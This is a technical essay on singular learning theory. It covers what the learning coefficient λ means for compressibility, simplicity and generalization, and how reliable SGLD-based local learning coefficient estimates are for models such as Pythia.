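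Ordinary rounding on a quadratic loss gives a factor of 4 per bit whatever λ is, because each extra bit halves the spacing, which quarters the average squared error. *Quantization robustness from dense representations of sparse functions* (2026) derives the same square law heuristically for an associative memory, a network that stores and recalls patterns. The measured factors are close enough to 4 that they probably reflect ordinary curvature, so they don't show that the true λ is near 0.4d.

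The scaling laws also show how much of the Pythia result could come from the amount of training data alone. The number of tokens grows 45-fold between step 2,000 and step 90,000. To keep the loss increase fixed, the law that Kumar and colleagues fitted requires 1.1 more bits per weight, or 2.2 times as many levels. Under the Pythia law, a model that needs 4 bits at step 2,000 needs 5.8 bits at step 90,000, or about 3.4 times as many levels. Both results extrapolate the laws to a different quantization scheme, but they predict a steady rise in n_q* without using the LLC.

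### Separating the coefficient from training time

The LLC estimates of the Pythia models rise with training step, smoothly except in the models from 14M to 70M. Urdshals and colleagues also plotted n_q* against training step and found curves much like the ones against the LLC estimate. Two quantities that both rise smoothly over the same period will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. The experiment was still a test of the LLC estimate, which might have fallen or jumped around, but it doesn't show that the estimate predicts compressibility better than the step count does.

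More training data may not be the cause either. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that the learning rate, the size of each training update, matters more. They followed SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens. Its quantization error rose early, stayed roughly constant until the learning rate decayed, and then rose sharply.

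They also trained their own 160M model on budgets from 10 to 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate at the end of each run. The quantization error after the decay was about the same for every budget. When they repeated Kumar and colleagues' design, in which the learning rate falls along a cosine curve throughout training, the error again rose with the number of tokens. With a constant rate followed by a short decay, the error grew more slowly for a 70M model and not at all for a 160M model. Kumar and colleagues had checked whether their result depended on the schedule, but only by training a single 30M model with a linear decay, which also lowers the rate throughout the run.

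In the 160M model, the total curvature stayed stable at a constant learning rate and rose abruptly during the decay, much like the quantization error. Ordinary rounding on a roughly quadratic loss would produce this similarity. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues hypothesize that a decaying learning rate takes the model into a sharper region of the loss.

Pythia's released training schedule also uses cosine decay, according to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026), so its later checkpoints have seen more data and have a lower learning rate. The smoothed training loss is lowest near step 50,000 for the 70M model and near step 76,000 for the 160M model, so excluding checkpoints after step 90,000 doesn't remove all the late training in which these models were getting worse. The late training after each minimum could be informative, because the step count keeps rising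 while the loss no longer falls. If n_q* followed the LLC estimate there better than it followed the step count, that would be evidence for a real connection between n_q* and the LLC.

A training run with a long phase at a constant learning rate would give a cleaner test, because the quantization error barely changes until the rate decays, while the number of steps keeps rising. If the LLC estimate reflects what limits rounding, it should also stay nearly flat and then rise during the decay. If it climbs steadily from the start, the Pythia correlation probably came from training time.

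One could also compare models trained on the same amount of data. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that, at similar loss, models trained with a higher peak learning rate or stronger weight decay had lower quantization error. Lau and colleagues had found that learning rate, batch size and momentum change LLC estimates in the direction expected of a complexity measure. Estimating the LLC of the models one quantizes would show whether it correctly ranks them by quantization error when the amount of training data is equal.

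Such a test should include total curvature as a competing predictor. If the LLC estimate predicts n_q* no better than curvature does, the quantization results give no reason to prefer the LLC estimate, which takes more compute. A correlation that remained after adjusting for curvature, loss and weight size would be stronger evidence of a link between the LLC and quantization.

*Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (Chen, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) compares full-precision and quantized versions of the same models. In randomly initialized models, rounding errors build up quickly from layer to layer. They build up much less in pretrained models, partly because an interaction that develops in the residual stream (the running sum that each layer adds to) during pretraining counteracts them. A network can therefore have a large low-loss region because its layers cancel one another's errors,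 even if it uses every weight.

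## Whether a low value means a simple function

Code lengths and rounding tests both concern a network's weights. A low λ does not guarantee that the network computes a simple function or that it will do well on new data, because a network can have one of these three properties without the others.

λ measures how precisely one must set the parameters of a particular model. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it on some fixed general-purpose computer. Changing the computer changes this length by at most a constant, and the definition doesn't involve a network at all. Generalization is how well a trained network predicts data from outside its training set.

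Lau and colleagues call λ a measure of "model complexity" and Kolmogorov complexity a measure of "model-independent complexity". Even within one architecture, λ can differ between parameters that compute the same function. The 10-10-10 linear network computes the same map at two minima, with λ = 50 at one and λ = 42 at the other.

### A lookup table with a low λ

To separate the two kinds of complexity, Lau and colleagues use a model with one parameter w between 0 and 1:

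f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x).

Here f₁ is a simple function, such as the identity, and f₂ is a random lookup table, which has no short program because any program for it must list every entry. The model computes f₁ at w = 1 and f₂ at w = 0.

They give λ = 1/2 for f₁ and 1/16 for f₂. To check these values, suppose the outputs have Gaussian noise of variance 1, and let D be the average of (f₁ − f₂)². If the data come from f₁, the excess loss at w is ½D(1 − w⁸)². Just below w = 1, this is about 32D(1 − w)², so the settings with excess loss below ε fill an interval of length proportional to √ε, and λ = 1/2. If the data come from f₂, the excess loss is ½Dw¹⁶, so the interval's length is proportional to ε^(1/16), and λ = 1/16.

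The model is therefore biased towards the lookup table. If we draw w at random, w⁸ is below 0.01 in 56% of draws and above 0.99 in 0.13%. When w⁸ is below 0.01, the model is almost exactly the table.

For a million data points, λ log₂ n is 10 bits for the identity and 1.2 bits for the table. The table's entries add nothing to the 1.2 bits because the sender and receiver already have them as part of the model. In Troiani and Murfet's Solomonoff bound, the entries would add to the constant, which covers the length of a program describing the model.

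These values of λ come from how the parameter enters the model. If we replace w⁸ by w, both functions have λ = 1/2. If we replace it by 1 − (1 − w)⁸, the two values swap. All three models can compute the same functions, and the Kolmogorov complexity of each function stays the same. λ is invariant under smooth changes of parameters with smooth inverses, but that doesn't apply here because w⁸ has zero slope at w = 0, so its inverse isn't smooth there.

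### Skalse's objection

Lau and colleagues wrote the example partly in response to Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). Skalse starts from the well-known puzzle that a large network can fit its training data with many functions, most of which would do badly on new data, yet training usually finds one that does well. Singular learning theory seems to offer the explanation that, with enough data, a Bayesian learner concentrates on solutions with low λ, these solutions are simple, and simple functions generalize.

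Skalse objects to the claim that solutions with low λ are simple. Which functions a model favors depends on the prior and on the map from parameters to functions, and Watanabe's theorems hold for a very wide range of such maps, including ones that favor complicated functions. Lau and colleagues accept this and agree that using a bias towards low λ to explain why networks prefer simple functions is "tautological", because λ is itself a measure of what the model favors.

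Skalse's own example doesn't work, however. It is a polynomial of degree four with 15 parameters, in which the constant term is one parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. Skalse argued that x⁴ has a lower λ than simpler polynomials because more changes to the parameters leave it unchanged. But if the data determine all five coefficients, each adds 1/2 to λ whether or not its true value is zero, as in the a·b·x model. So λ is 5/2 for every polynomial the model can compute. Only the multiplicity differs, at 11 for the constant function 1 and 7 for x⁴, which slightly favors the constant. Skalse's point does hold for the w⁸ model.

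In the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Daniel Murfet, one of the developers of the LLC, agreed that Kolmogorov complexity and λ measure different things. Kolmogorov complexity is the number of bits needed to write a program down, while λ measures the bits needed to refine a parameter setting that is already nearly right. Murfet thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data points can generalize at all, but was far from explaining why neural networks do so on natural data. Murfet conceded that some introductory writing had given readers the impression that it had explained this.

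### Whether neural networks are different

Lau and colleagues consider the w⁸ model contrived, because its parameter only mixes two functions chosen in advance. A network's weights define the algorithm it runs, so they are more like source code than a tuning constant. Lau and colleagues therefore conjecture that λ could be model-independent in some way for neural networks, and perhaps for a broader class of models. They don't say exactly what that would mean, and leave the question to future work. Skalse also expects low λ to go with simplicity in neural networks, but regards this as an assumption that the theory doesn't supply.

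One commenter gave an argument for the assumption. Suppose a network with three hidden units generated the data, and we fit a network with four. The spare unit can copy one of the others and take over part of its output, or it can have zero output weights and arbitrary input weights. This freedom lowers λ, but it disappears if fitting the data requires all four units. Similarly, λ rises with the rank of the target in the 10-10-10 linear network. If we call a function simple when a small network can compute it, low λ goes with simplicity in these examples.

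A lower λ doesn't mean a shorter program, though. The identity map has a very short program, but its rank is 10, so its λ is 50. A random map of rank 2 takes 36 numbers to specify, but its λ is lower, at 42.

Skalse prefers an explanation that doesn't use λ. In this explanation, randomly drawn weights produce a particular function with probability roughly 2^(−K), where K is the function's complexity, and training is roughly like sampling from the weights that fit the data. The explanation depends on how much of parameter space each function occupies, including the constant in the volume law, whereas λ describes only how fast the volume shrinks.

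### Programs as parameters

Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, study a model whose parameters are the source code of a Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer whose program is a table that gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move for each combination of internal state and tape symbol. Murfet and Troiani let each entry be a probability distribution over possible values. A universal machine, which can run any such table, simulates the program for a fixed number of steps and draws a new value every time it reads an entry. Ordinary programs are then points in a continuous parameter space, and each program that gives the right answers has its own λ.

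Two programs that compute the same function can have different λ, and with enough data a Bayesian learner favors the one with the lower λ. One example is a program with 30 parameters that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. When it is run for two steps on six short strings, the loss curves in only 4 of the 30 directions. Many of the program's entries don't affect the loss to second order because the program never reaches them or no longer depends on them.

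A low λ doesn't have to mean a short program either. Murfet's *Simple versus Short* (2024) points out that error correction can also lower λ. Suppose a program reads one entry three times and takes the majority. If each reading is wrong with probability w, the output is wrong with probability 3w² − 2w³. In the model of Murfet and Troiani, the loss behaves like the square of this probability, about 9w⁴, so with everything else held fixed, λ is 1/4, compared with 1/2 for an entry read once. The majority vote makes the program longer and slower but lowers λ in this direction.

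A program can't correct an error in its last step, so Murfet and Troiani restrict which errors the model allows in their general result. If there are k kinds of allowed error and the program still gives the right output after any C of them, then λ is at most k/(2(C + 1)). For the string-checking program, allowing 24 of the 30 kinds gives a bound of 6, compared with 12 without error correction. That bound doesn't apply when all 30 are allowed. The extra code for a majority vote can also contain errors, so adding error correction doesn't always lower λ for the whole program.

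Neural networks may have something similar. *Simple versus Short* suggests "backup heads" as a candidate. These are attention heads that take over when another head stops working. It is not known whether training favors error correction.

Despite these results, λ still depends on the model. Murfet and Troiani note that a different universal machine gives a different loss geometry. For example, a universal machine could recognize part of a program and look up the result instead of running that part. Errors in the skipped part would then have no effect, and its structure would no longer show up in the loss. A theorem limits how much the choice of machine can affect Kolmogorov complexity. Murfet and Troiani know of no such theorem for the geometry, and say it is unclear what one could hope to prove.

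### The λ/n result

λ does have a proven connection to generalization. Watanabe showed that for a Bayesian learner with n training examples, the expected excess loss on a new example is about λ/n, the same rate as in the code that sends one data point at a time.

In the discussion of Skalse's post, Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, cited this result as evidence that the theory is informative about generalization. He also pointed out that the theory accounts for the map from parameters to functions, because λ depends on it. But we can't tell from the theory which maps give simple functions a low λ.

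The λ in this formula is the global learning coefficient for the true distribution, so λ/n measures how easily the model learns that distribution. In the w⁸ model, the expected excess loss is 1/(16n) if the data come from the random lookup table, which is eight times smaller than the 1/(2n) expected if they come from the identity.

Guarantees based on description length also don't depend on a special definition of simplicity. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* explains that a classification rule with a shorter description has a tighter bound on its error, and that the bound holds for any code chosen before seeing the data, even one that gives a random lookup table a one-bit description.

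The λ/n result also makes several assumptions:

- The learner averages its predictions over the whole posterior, instead of using one network.
- The training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution.
- The model contains the true distribution. Under relatively finite variance, the result can still hold for the excess over the model's best loss.
- n is large enough for the asymptotic formula to apply.

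Researchers disagree about how large n must be. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that at finite n the errors in the approximation could be exponentially large in something like the number of parameters. Murfet considers this an empirical question. The free energy formula has worked well in small models with fairly little data, but nobody knows whether it works for large language models. Skalse adds that classical learning theory already explains why models generalize when data are unlimited, so the puzzle is how networks generalize from relatively few examples.

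### Why it may not hold for gradient descent

Ordinary training produces one network, not an average over the posterior. A single network drawn at random from the posterior has an expected excess loss of about (λ + ν)/n, where ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the loss on individual examples varies across the posterior. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, λ and ν both equal d/2, so a single random draw has twice the expected excess loss of the posterior average.

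Gradient descent doesn't draw from the posterior either. Suppose that training the w⁸ model finds the setting with the lowest training loss. The result depends only on which mixtures of f₁ and f₂ the model can compute, so the exponent 8 makes no difference. For large n, the expected excess loss is 1/(4n) whether the data come from the table or from the identity. This is four times the Bayesian value for the table and half of it for the identity.

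Gradient descent may also fail to find that setting in a reasonable time. The gradient with respect to w contains the factor 8w⁷, which is less than one millionth at w = 0.1. A run that starts there would stay close to the lookup table for a very long time, even if the data came from the identity. The length of that time depends on the starting point and the learning rate, which do not affect λ.

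Skalse doesn't consider the difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning a serious problem, because experiments suggest that they behave similarly. Murfet thinks the difference is probably larger. Another commenter pointed to networks trained on modular addition, which sometimes memorize the examples instead of learning the general rule. Skalse replied that the memorizing solution also has some posterior probability, so we should expect networks to find it occasionally. One could test this by checking whether networks memorize about as often as the posterior predicts.

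Lau and colleagues suspect that stochastic gradient descent shares the Bayesian bias towards low λ, but they say it is "unknown" whether the connection between λ and generalization holds outside Bayesian learning. In their image classifiers, lower LLC estimates correlated with higher test accuracy, but this result comes from one architecture and does not test the λ/n formula.

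## Whether the absolute size of an estimate can be trusted

The λ/n formula for generalization and the λ log n code length both depend on the actual value of λ, so an estimate that is ten times too low makes both predictions ten times too low. For linear networks and a few other small models, theory gives the true value, and a well-tuned sampler usually comes close. Nobody knows the true value for a large language model, but a calculation shows that the usual sampler settings could not return a large coefficient even if the model had one.

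### Linear networks

Lau and colleagues tested their estimator on randomly generated deep linear networks, for which Aoyagi's formula gives the global learning coefficient. They drew the weights at random and reduced the rank of each weight matrix with probability one half. They used each network's own outputs as training data, so the generated weights were a global minimum. SGLD started from these weights with γ = 1 and the recommended temperature.

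| Parameters (approx.) | Networks | Data points | SGLD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 million | 99 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| 10 million | 93 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| 100 million | 54 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |

The estimates followed the theoretical values closely at every size, and they stayed accurate when the sampler started from weights found by ordinary training. Lau and colleagues plot the relative errors but don't report an average. Some chains diverged, and the counts exclude those networks.

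Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC of any global minimum, but the generated weights may be at a minimum with a higher LLC. For the 10-10-10 network with a rank-2 target, the generator can produce a B of full rank and an A of rank 2. The LLC there is 50, but the formula gives 42. An estimate of 42 would therefore match the formula but be 16% too low. Hitchcock and Hoogland avoid this problem by constructing minima whose LLC they can calculate. These include "special" minima, which have the lowest LLC, and "generic" minima, whose LLC can be higher.

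### What the step size does

For a quadratic loss, we can calculate how the step size distorts an estimate. Along a direction with curvature μ, SGLD samples from a Gaussian with precision s = nβμ + γ. A step of size η multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηs/2 and adds noise of variance η. The variance of the displacement settles at 1/(s(1 − ηs/4)), whereas exact sampling would give 1/s. This direction's contribution to λ̂ is therefore too high by a factor of 1/(1 − ηs/4). The error is 7% at ηs = 0.25 and 100% at ηs = 2, and the chain diverges at ηs = 4.

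A step small enough for the steepest direction may be too small for the others. The variance along a direction takes about 1/(ηs) steps to get most of the way to its final value. If ηs = 0.25 in the steepest direction, a direction a thousand times less steep needs about 4,000 steps, and a shorter chain underestimates that direction's contribution.

Real losses can grow faster than a quadratic. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights. Far from the minimum of a ten-layer network, the gradient can therefore grow like the 19th power of the distance. A step that overshoots can lead to a larger one, and this can repeat until the numbers overflow.

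Rescaling each weight's step by its recent gradients (preconditioning) makes estimates more reliable. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on special minima of networks with 100,000 to 100 million parameters. Every sampler had an average error of zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of the plain SGLD runs at those step sizes diverged. The two samplers with adaptive step sizes, RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD and a variant modeled on the Adam optimizer, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less from network to network. However, the Adam variant's estimates get worse gradually as the step size grows, and its loss traces don't clearly show the problem.

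The direction of the error also depended on the minimum. Plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at generic minima but consistently low ones at special minima. The two adaptive samplers consistently overestimated the LLC at generic minima. Nobody knows which kind of minimum an ordinary network has reached, so researchers can't simply subtract these biases. The tests at generic minima stop at about 10,000 parameters because calculating the exact LLC becomes infeasible for larger networks.

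### Other models with known coefficients

There is less evidence for nonlinear networks. One test used one-layer networks with about 500 to 8,000 neurons that had learned to add two numbers modulo a prime p. The estimates were within about a factor of two of the theoretical prediction and grew linearly with p, as predicted. When networks instead had to memorize a random table, the estimates grew roughly with p², also as predicted. The prediction for addition assumes an idealized network that uses a single circuit, while the trained networks had at least four, so some of the discrepancy may come from the prediction rather than the sampler.

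Those results led Lakkapragada (2025) to run similar tests on simpler models in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*. One test fitted 500 data points with polynomials of degrees 1 to 1,000. A polynomial of degree k has k + 1 coefficients and is a regular model, so λ is (k + 1)/2. The estimates were lower than this and fell further when the inputs came from a narrower interval.

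The estimates here are probably low because most of the coefficients barely affect the loss. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, x¹⁰ is never above 0.001. With γ = 1 and the recommended nβ of about 80, the soft-count formula gives its coefficient a contribution of a few millionths instead of ½. The number of data points also caps the estimate at 250, although λ is about 500 at degree 1,000. For both reasons, even a perfect sampler would have returned low values. Lakkapragada suggests instead that restricting the inputs to an interval makes the model singular because different polynomials could agree there, but that can't be right, since two polynomials that agree on a whole interval have the same coefficients.

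Lakkapragada also tested linear networks with 100 inputs, r hidden units and 100 outputs, where λ is 100r − 0.5r². The curve fitted to the estimates had the right shape, but its terms were 87.3r − 0.429r², so the coefficients were about 13% and 14% too low.

*The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (Chun, 2026) reports an error in the opposite direction. The model was a single linear layer with five inputs, four outputs and no bias, so it had 20 weights. Its λ is 10 if the inputs vary in all five dimensions and 8 if they lie in a four-dimensional subspace, a restriction that some normalization layers impose.

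| Inputs | λ | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All five dimensions | 10 | 12.05 ± 0.28 |
| Flat subspace | 8 | 9.94 ± 0.15 |
| Difference | 2 | 2.11 |

Each estimate is about 20% too high, but the difference between them is nearly right. With a quadratic loss, exact sampling can't give more than 10 for 20 weights, so the excess in the first row must come from the sampler. The excess also varies. In a separate experiment with a layer of the same size and unrestricted inputs, Chun's median estimate was 10.38.

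Chun then put a small bump in the flat subspace. In theory any bump restores λ to 10, an increase of 2, because the inputs then span all five dimensions. A narrow bump of height 0.5 raised the estimate by only 0.03, and one of height 2 raised it by 0.33. Few data points fell on the bump, so the loss hardly curved in the new directions.

The method failed for a layer with 12 inputs and 10 outputs. Restricting the inputs should lower λ by 5, but the median drop was 3.68, with a standard deviation of 2.07. Results from different random seeds clustered near 3 and near 7 to 8 rather than near 5. Chun calls this an estimator failure and suggests more chains, a longer burn-in or a better choice of γ. Lau and colleagues got accurate estimates for networks almost a million times larger than this 120-weight layer. They tuned the step size separately for each size class, whereas Chun used one step size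 throughout.

### Why the Pythia estimates are in the hundreds

Urdshals and colleagues estimated the LLC of Pythia models with nβ = 30 and γ = 300, using a preconditioned sampler. Each estimate used four chains of 200 steps, or 100 steps for models with at least a billion parameters. One estimate for the 6.9B model took about 3.5 hours on an Nvidia H200 GPU.

The estimates are in the hundreds for models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The baseline d/2, half the number of parameters, is 7 million for the smallest model and 3.45 billion for the largest. Urdshals and colleagues discuss this gap under the heading "Unrealistic values for large networks".

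The code length formula shows how unrealistic such values are. With λ = 300 and 100 billion training tokens, the leading term λ log₂ n is about 11,000 bits (1.4 kilobytes), or about a fifth of a bit for each of the 50,304 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary. The omitted constants could be large, but it is hard to believe that they account for nearly everything a language model has learned.

The definition of the estimate explains the low values. Since λ̂ is nβ times the average increase in loss, an estimate of 300 at nβ = 30 means the sampled networks are on average 10 nats per token worse than the trained one. Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary gives a loss of 10.8 nats. If the trained model has a loss of 2 nats and the sampled networks all guess uniformly, the estimate is 30 × 8.8, or about 265.

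Much larger estimates would require impossibly high losses. If the data determined all the parameters of a billion-parameter model, λ would be 500 million, and the average increase in loss at nβ = 30 would have to be about 17 million nats. Even λ = 1 million would require an increase of 33,000 nats. A network that is confidently wrong can have a higher loss than uniform guessing, but not by that much. So at this setting the estimate could not reach the millions, even if the true coefficient did.

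A higher nβ removes this ceiling. The table gives the average increase in loss, in nats, for each λ. The second and third settings are the recommended values of nβ for a million and a billion data points.

| λ | nβ = 30 | nβ = 72,000 | nβ = 48 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| 1 million | 33,000 | 14 | 0.02 |
| 500 million | 17 million | 6,900 | 10 |

The volume law describes small increases in loss, so an estimate measures λ only if its settings give a small increase. Under the recommended β = 1/log n, nβ = 30 suits a dataset of about 150 points. Urdshals and colleagues write that the recommended temperature doesn't give stable estimates for their models.

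A higher nβ also takes more compute. If nβ rises a thousandfold, the steepest directions become about a thousand times steeper, and the step size has to shrink by the same factor. Plain SGLD then needs about a thousand times as many steps to sample directions near the threshold where the estimate starts to count them. For the 6.9B model, an estimate that took 3.5 hours would take nearly five months.

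The accurate results on linear networks are weak evidence that the estimates for Pythia are accurate. The ratio nβ/γ, which determines the smallest curvature the estimate can detect, was between 8,700 and 72,000 in the linear network tests and 0.1 for Pythia. The chains for the linear networks were also 50 to 500 times longer than those for Pythia.

Urdshals and colleagues describe the correlation between their estimates and quantization as an independent check on the estimates. But it only checks how the estimates change, not their absolute size, because multiplying every estimate by a million would leave R² the same.

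### How far the draws move

Ji and colleagues measured how far SGLD moves the weights of Pythia-1B. They sampled five single components and the full model at each of four checkpoints, with two chains for each of the 24 combinations. The chains ran for 160 steps with γ = 100 and nβ of 636 or 1,700, which are standard settings for a widely used implementation of the estimator. The inputs were the bracket strings from their other experiments.

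At a step size of 10⁻⁵, the median chain ended with its weights displaced by 3 times their typical size, and at 10⁻⁴ by 6.9 times. None of the 48 chains ended in the region that preserves the model's predictions, at any of these settings.

The displacement was the same at both temperatures because it comes almost entirely from the noise. Each step adds noise of variance η to every weight, so after 160 steps the standard deviation is √(160η), which is 0.04 for the smaller step size. The gradient term was less than half a percent of the size of the noise. The pull towards the trained weights was also weak, since at γ = 100 it would eventually hold each weight to a spread of 0.1, which is several times the size of a typical weight.

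Although the gradient term was small, it always pushed towards lower loss on the bracket strings. Pythia was never trained specifically on such strings, so its loss on them could still fall, and the chains in effect fine-tuned the model. At the smaller step size, the median estimate was −172 for nβ = 636 and −544 for nβ = 1,700. At the larger step size, the chains for the full model and for the MLP block diverged.

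Greatly increasing γ, the strength of the pull toward the trained weights, doesn't solve the problem. Keeping the displacement at about 5% of a typical weight would require a γ of about 700,000. The gradient would then be negligible compared with the pull, and the chain would sample only the Gaussian around the trained weights. Ji and colleagues therefore discard any draw that changes the predictions too much, instead of trying to tune the chain.

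A control run switched off the loss gradient and used the settings from an earlier sweep (nβ = 1.77). For the full model at the final checkpoint, the loss at the scored positions rose from 1.4 nats to 10.6 with the gradient and to 11.6 without it. Random noise alone raised the loss slightly more than the full sampler did. Both losses are close to the 10.8 nats of uniform guessing, so an estimate from such a chain mostly reflects how badly random noise damages the model.

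Even the choice of which draws to average changed the size of the estimates. In the same sweep, averaging only the last 60 draws instead of all the updates raised the typical estimate by a factor of 1.89, excluding estimates near zero. The loss was still rising within those 60 draws in 90% of cases, so longer chains would probably have given even higher estimates.

Urdshals and colleagues used ordinary text and a preconditioned sampler instead, so their weights may have moved by a different amount. But the average loss of their draws was 10 nats above the trained model's, so the draws were far outside the region where predictions are preserved.

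### Checking an estimate

The simplest check is to divide λ̂ by nβ, which gives the average increase in loss. If this is several nats for a language model, the sampled networks are broken, and λ̂ gives no information about the limit of small increases.

Repeating the estimate at several temperatures is another useful check. When the volume law holds, doubling nβ halves the average increase in loss and leaves λ̂ unchanged. If the increase stays the same, λ̂ doubles, which means the noise or the pull towards w* determines where the draws land. An estimate that levels off over a wide range of nβ is much more credible, though it could still rise again once the sampler reaches flatter directions.

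The loss should be flat over the draws that go into the average. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a large underestimate. They also recommend calculating how often a standard correction for numerical errors would reject a step. The correction compares the probability of a step with that of its reverse, and the sampler only records the result without rejecting anything. They aim for an average acceptance of 0.9 to 0.95. Lower acceptance means that the step size is too large, and higher acceptance means that it could grow to save time. (Their text gives these two adjustments the wrong way round.)

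Independent chains should agree. When Ji and colleagues sampled seven components of Pythia-1B at a range of temperatures, they required close agreement among four chains and the equivalent of at least 400 independent draws. Only 405 of 630 cases passed. Many of the failures were at an nβ of 100,000 or more, where the steepest directions force a small step, and these settings matter most for measuring a large λ.

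One should also record how far the draws move relative to the typical size of the weights, and how much they change the model's predictions. These checks are needed even when the loss trace is flat, because a thoroughly broken network also has a flat loss trace.

Finally, the sampler should recover a known coefficient with the settings one intends to use. The 10-10-10 linear network shows why the settings matter. Suppose the inputs and the noise have variance 1, and T has two singular values of 1 and the rest zero. At the minimum with B = I, the loss has curvature 2 in 20 directions and 1 in 80, and λ is 50. A perfect sampler would return about 5 with nβ = 30 and γ = 300, but almost exactly 50 with nβ = 72,000 and γ = 1.

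## Comparing training stages and training runs

An estimate that is far too low can still be useful for comparing networks if the error is about the same for each. This is most likely when the architecture, data and sampler settings are fixed and only the checkpoint or training recipe changes. Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates this way, between models with "shared context", when the true λ is unknown.

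### Training recipes

Lau and colleagues compared training runs of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, using stochastic gradient descent and changing one setting at a time. A higher learning rate, a smaller batch size and a higher momentum (the share of each update that carries over to the next) each gave a lower estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC) and higher test accuracy. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so it could not be used to tell the training settings apart. The results for learning rate and batch size were similar with and without momentum. Stronger L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, also lowered the LLC estimate. They did not test how the settings interact.

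The link between lower estimates and better accuracy fits the λ/n result, but a higher learning rate could lower the estimate without changing λ. Gradient descent with learning rate η cannot settle along a direction with curvature above 2/η, because each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. The limit is 200 for η = 0.01 and 20 for η = 0.1. If nβ/γ is 0.1, as in the Pythia estimates, a direction with curvature 200 adds 0.48 to the estimate and one with curvature 20 adds 0.33, although both add ½ to λ.

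Differences in confidence could have a similar effect. When a classifier gives the correct label a probability p, the curvature of the loss with respect to that label's score is p(1 − p). This is 0.0099 for p = 0.99 and about 0.001 for p = 0.999. A recipe that fits the training images more confidently can therefore have a lower estimate only because its loss is closer to zero. Comparing the runs at equal training loss and at several values of nβ would help rule out both explanations.

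### Optimizers

*NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD* (Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2024) compares SGD with natural gradient descent (NGD). NGD multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, so it takes relatively large steps in flat directions. Saghir and colleagues predicted that this would drive training away from highly degenerate regions and lead to higher LLC estimates.

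One study compared natural gradient descent (NGD) with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) by training fully connected and convolutional networks on small images of handwritten digits and items of clothing. The estimated local learning coefficient was higher for NGD over a range of network sizes. The study also varied a smoothing constant that NGD adds to the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. With a very large constant, NGD behaves like SGD with a smaller learning rate. More smoothing lowered the estimate, as expected if the Fisher matrix causes the difference.

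In another test, they trained a network with SGD until the loss and the estimate had stabilized, then continued from the same weights with each optimizer. The estimate often rose under NGD, while under SGD it stayed level or rose more slowly. Raising the SGD learning rate a hundredfold after the split didn't raise the estimate, so larger steps alone don't explain the rise under NGD.

The total curvature was also higher for NGD. The experiments therefore show that NGD reaches sharper solutions, but they don't establish that λ is higher. That would require the difference to persist as nβ rises.

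*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) argues that Adam and Muon, two optimizers common in language model training, lose gradient descent's bias towards simple solutions. Muon makes the update to a weight matrix about equally large in all its singular directions. In one experiment, transformers learned a task with offsets of 1, 2, 3, −2 and −3. The one trained with SGD also handled an offset of −1, but the one trained with Muon did not. The argument for Adam is less direct because it relies on a simplified version of Adam, which follows the same equations as a simplified Muon in a very simple linear network. These results concern singular values and generalization, so they don't show that Adam or Muon leads to a higher λ. Repeating the NGD experiments with these optimizers could test whether they do.

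### Stages of training

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout the training of two small transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads. The other had about 50,000 parameters and was trained to do linear regression from examples in its input. Each input contained pairs (x, y) generated from a new random linear rule, and the model had to predict y for the next x.

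They smoothed the curve of estimates, calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and marked a boundary wherever the slope was close to zero. This divided each run into five stages. They then looked for changes in the model's behavior and internal structure during each stage.

| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one |
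| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Forms heads that attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and help predict what followed it |
| LM5 | after 17,000 | No significant change found |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Learns the best guess that ignores the examples |
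| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many normalization weights shrink to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | Both trends continue, and the shrinkage spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | after 320,000 | No significant change found |

The estimate rose during LR2, when the regression model learned to use the examples, but fell during LM3, LR3 and LR4. Hoogland and colleagues interpret a fall as a simplification of the model's internal computation. They suggest only that the simplification in LM3 may involve interactions between attention heads. For LR3 and LR4, they conjecture that once many normalization weights are zero, the output no longer depends on many of the other parameters, which could explain part of the fall.

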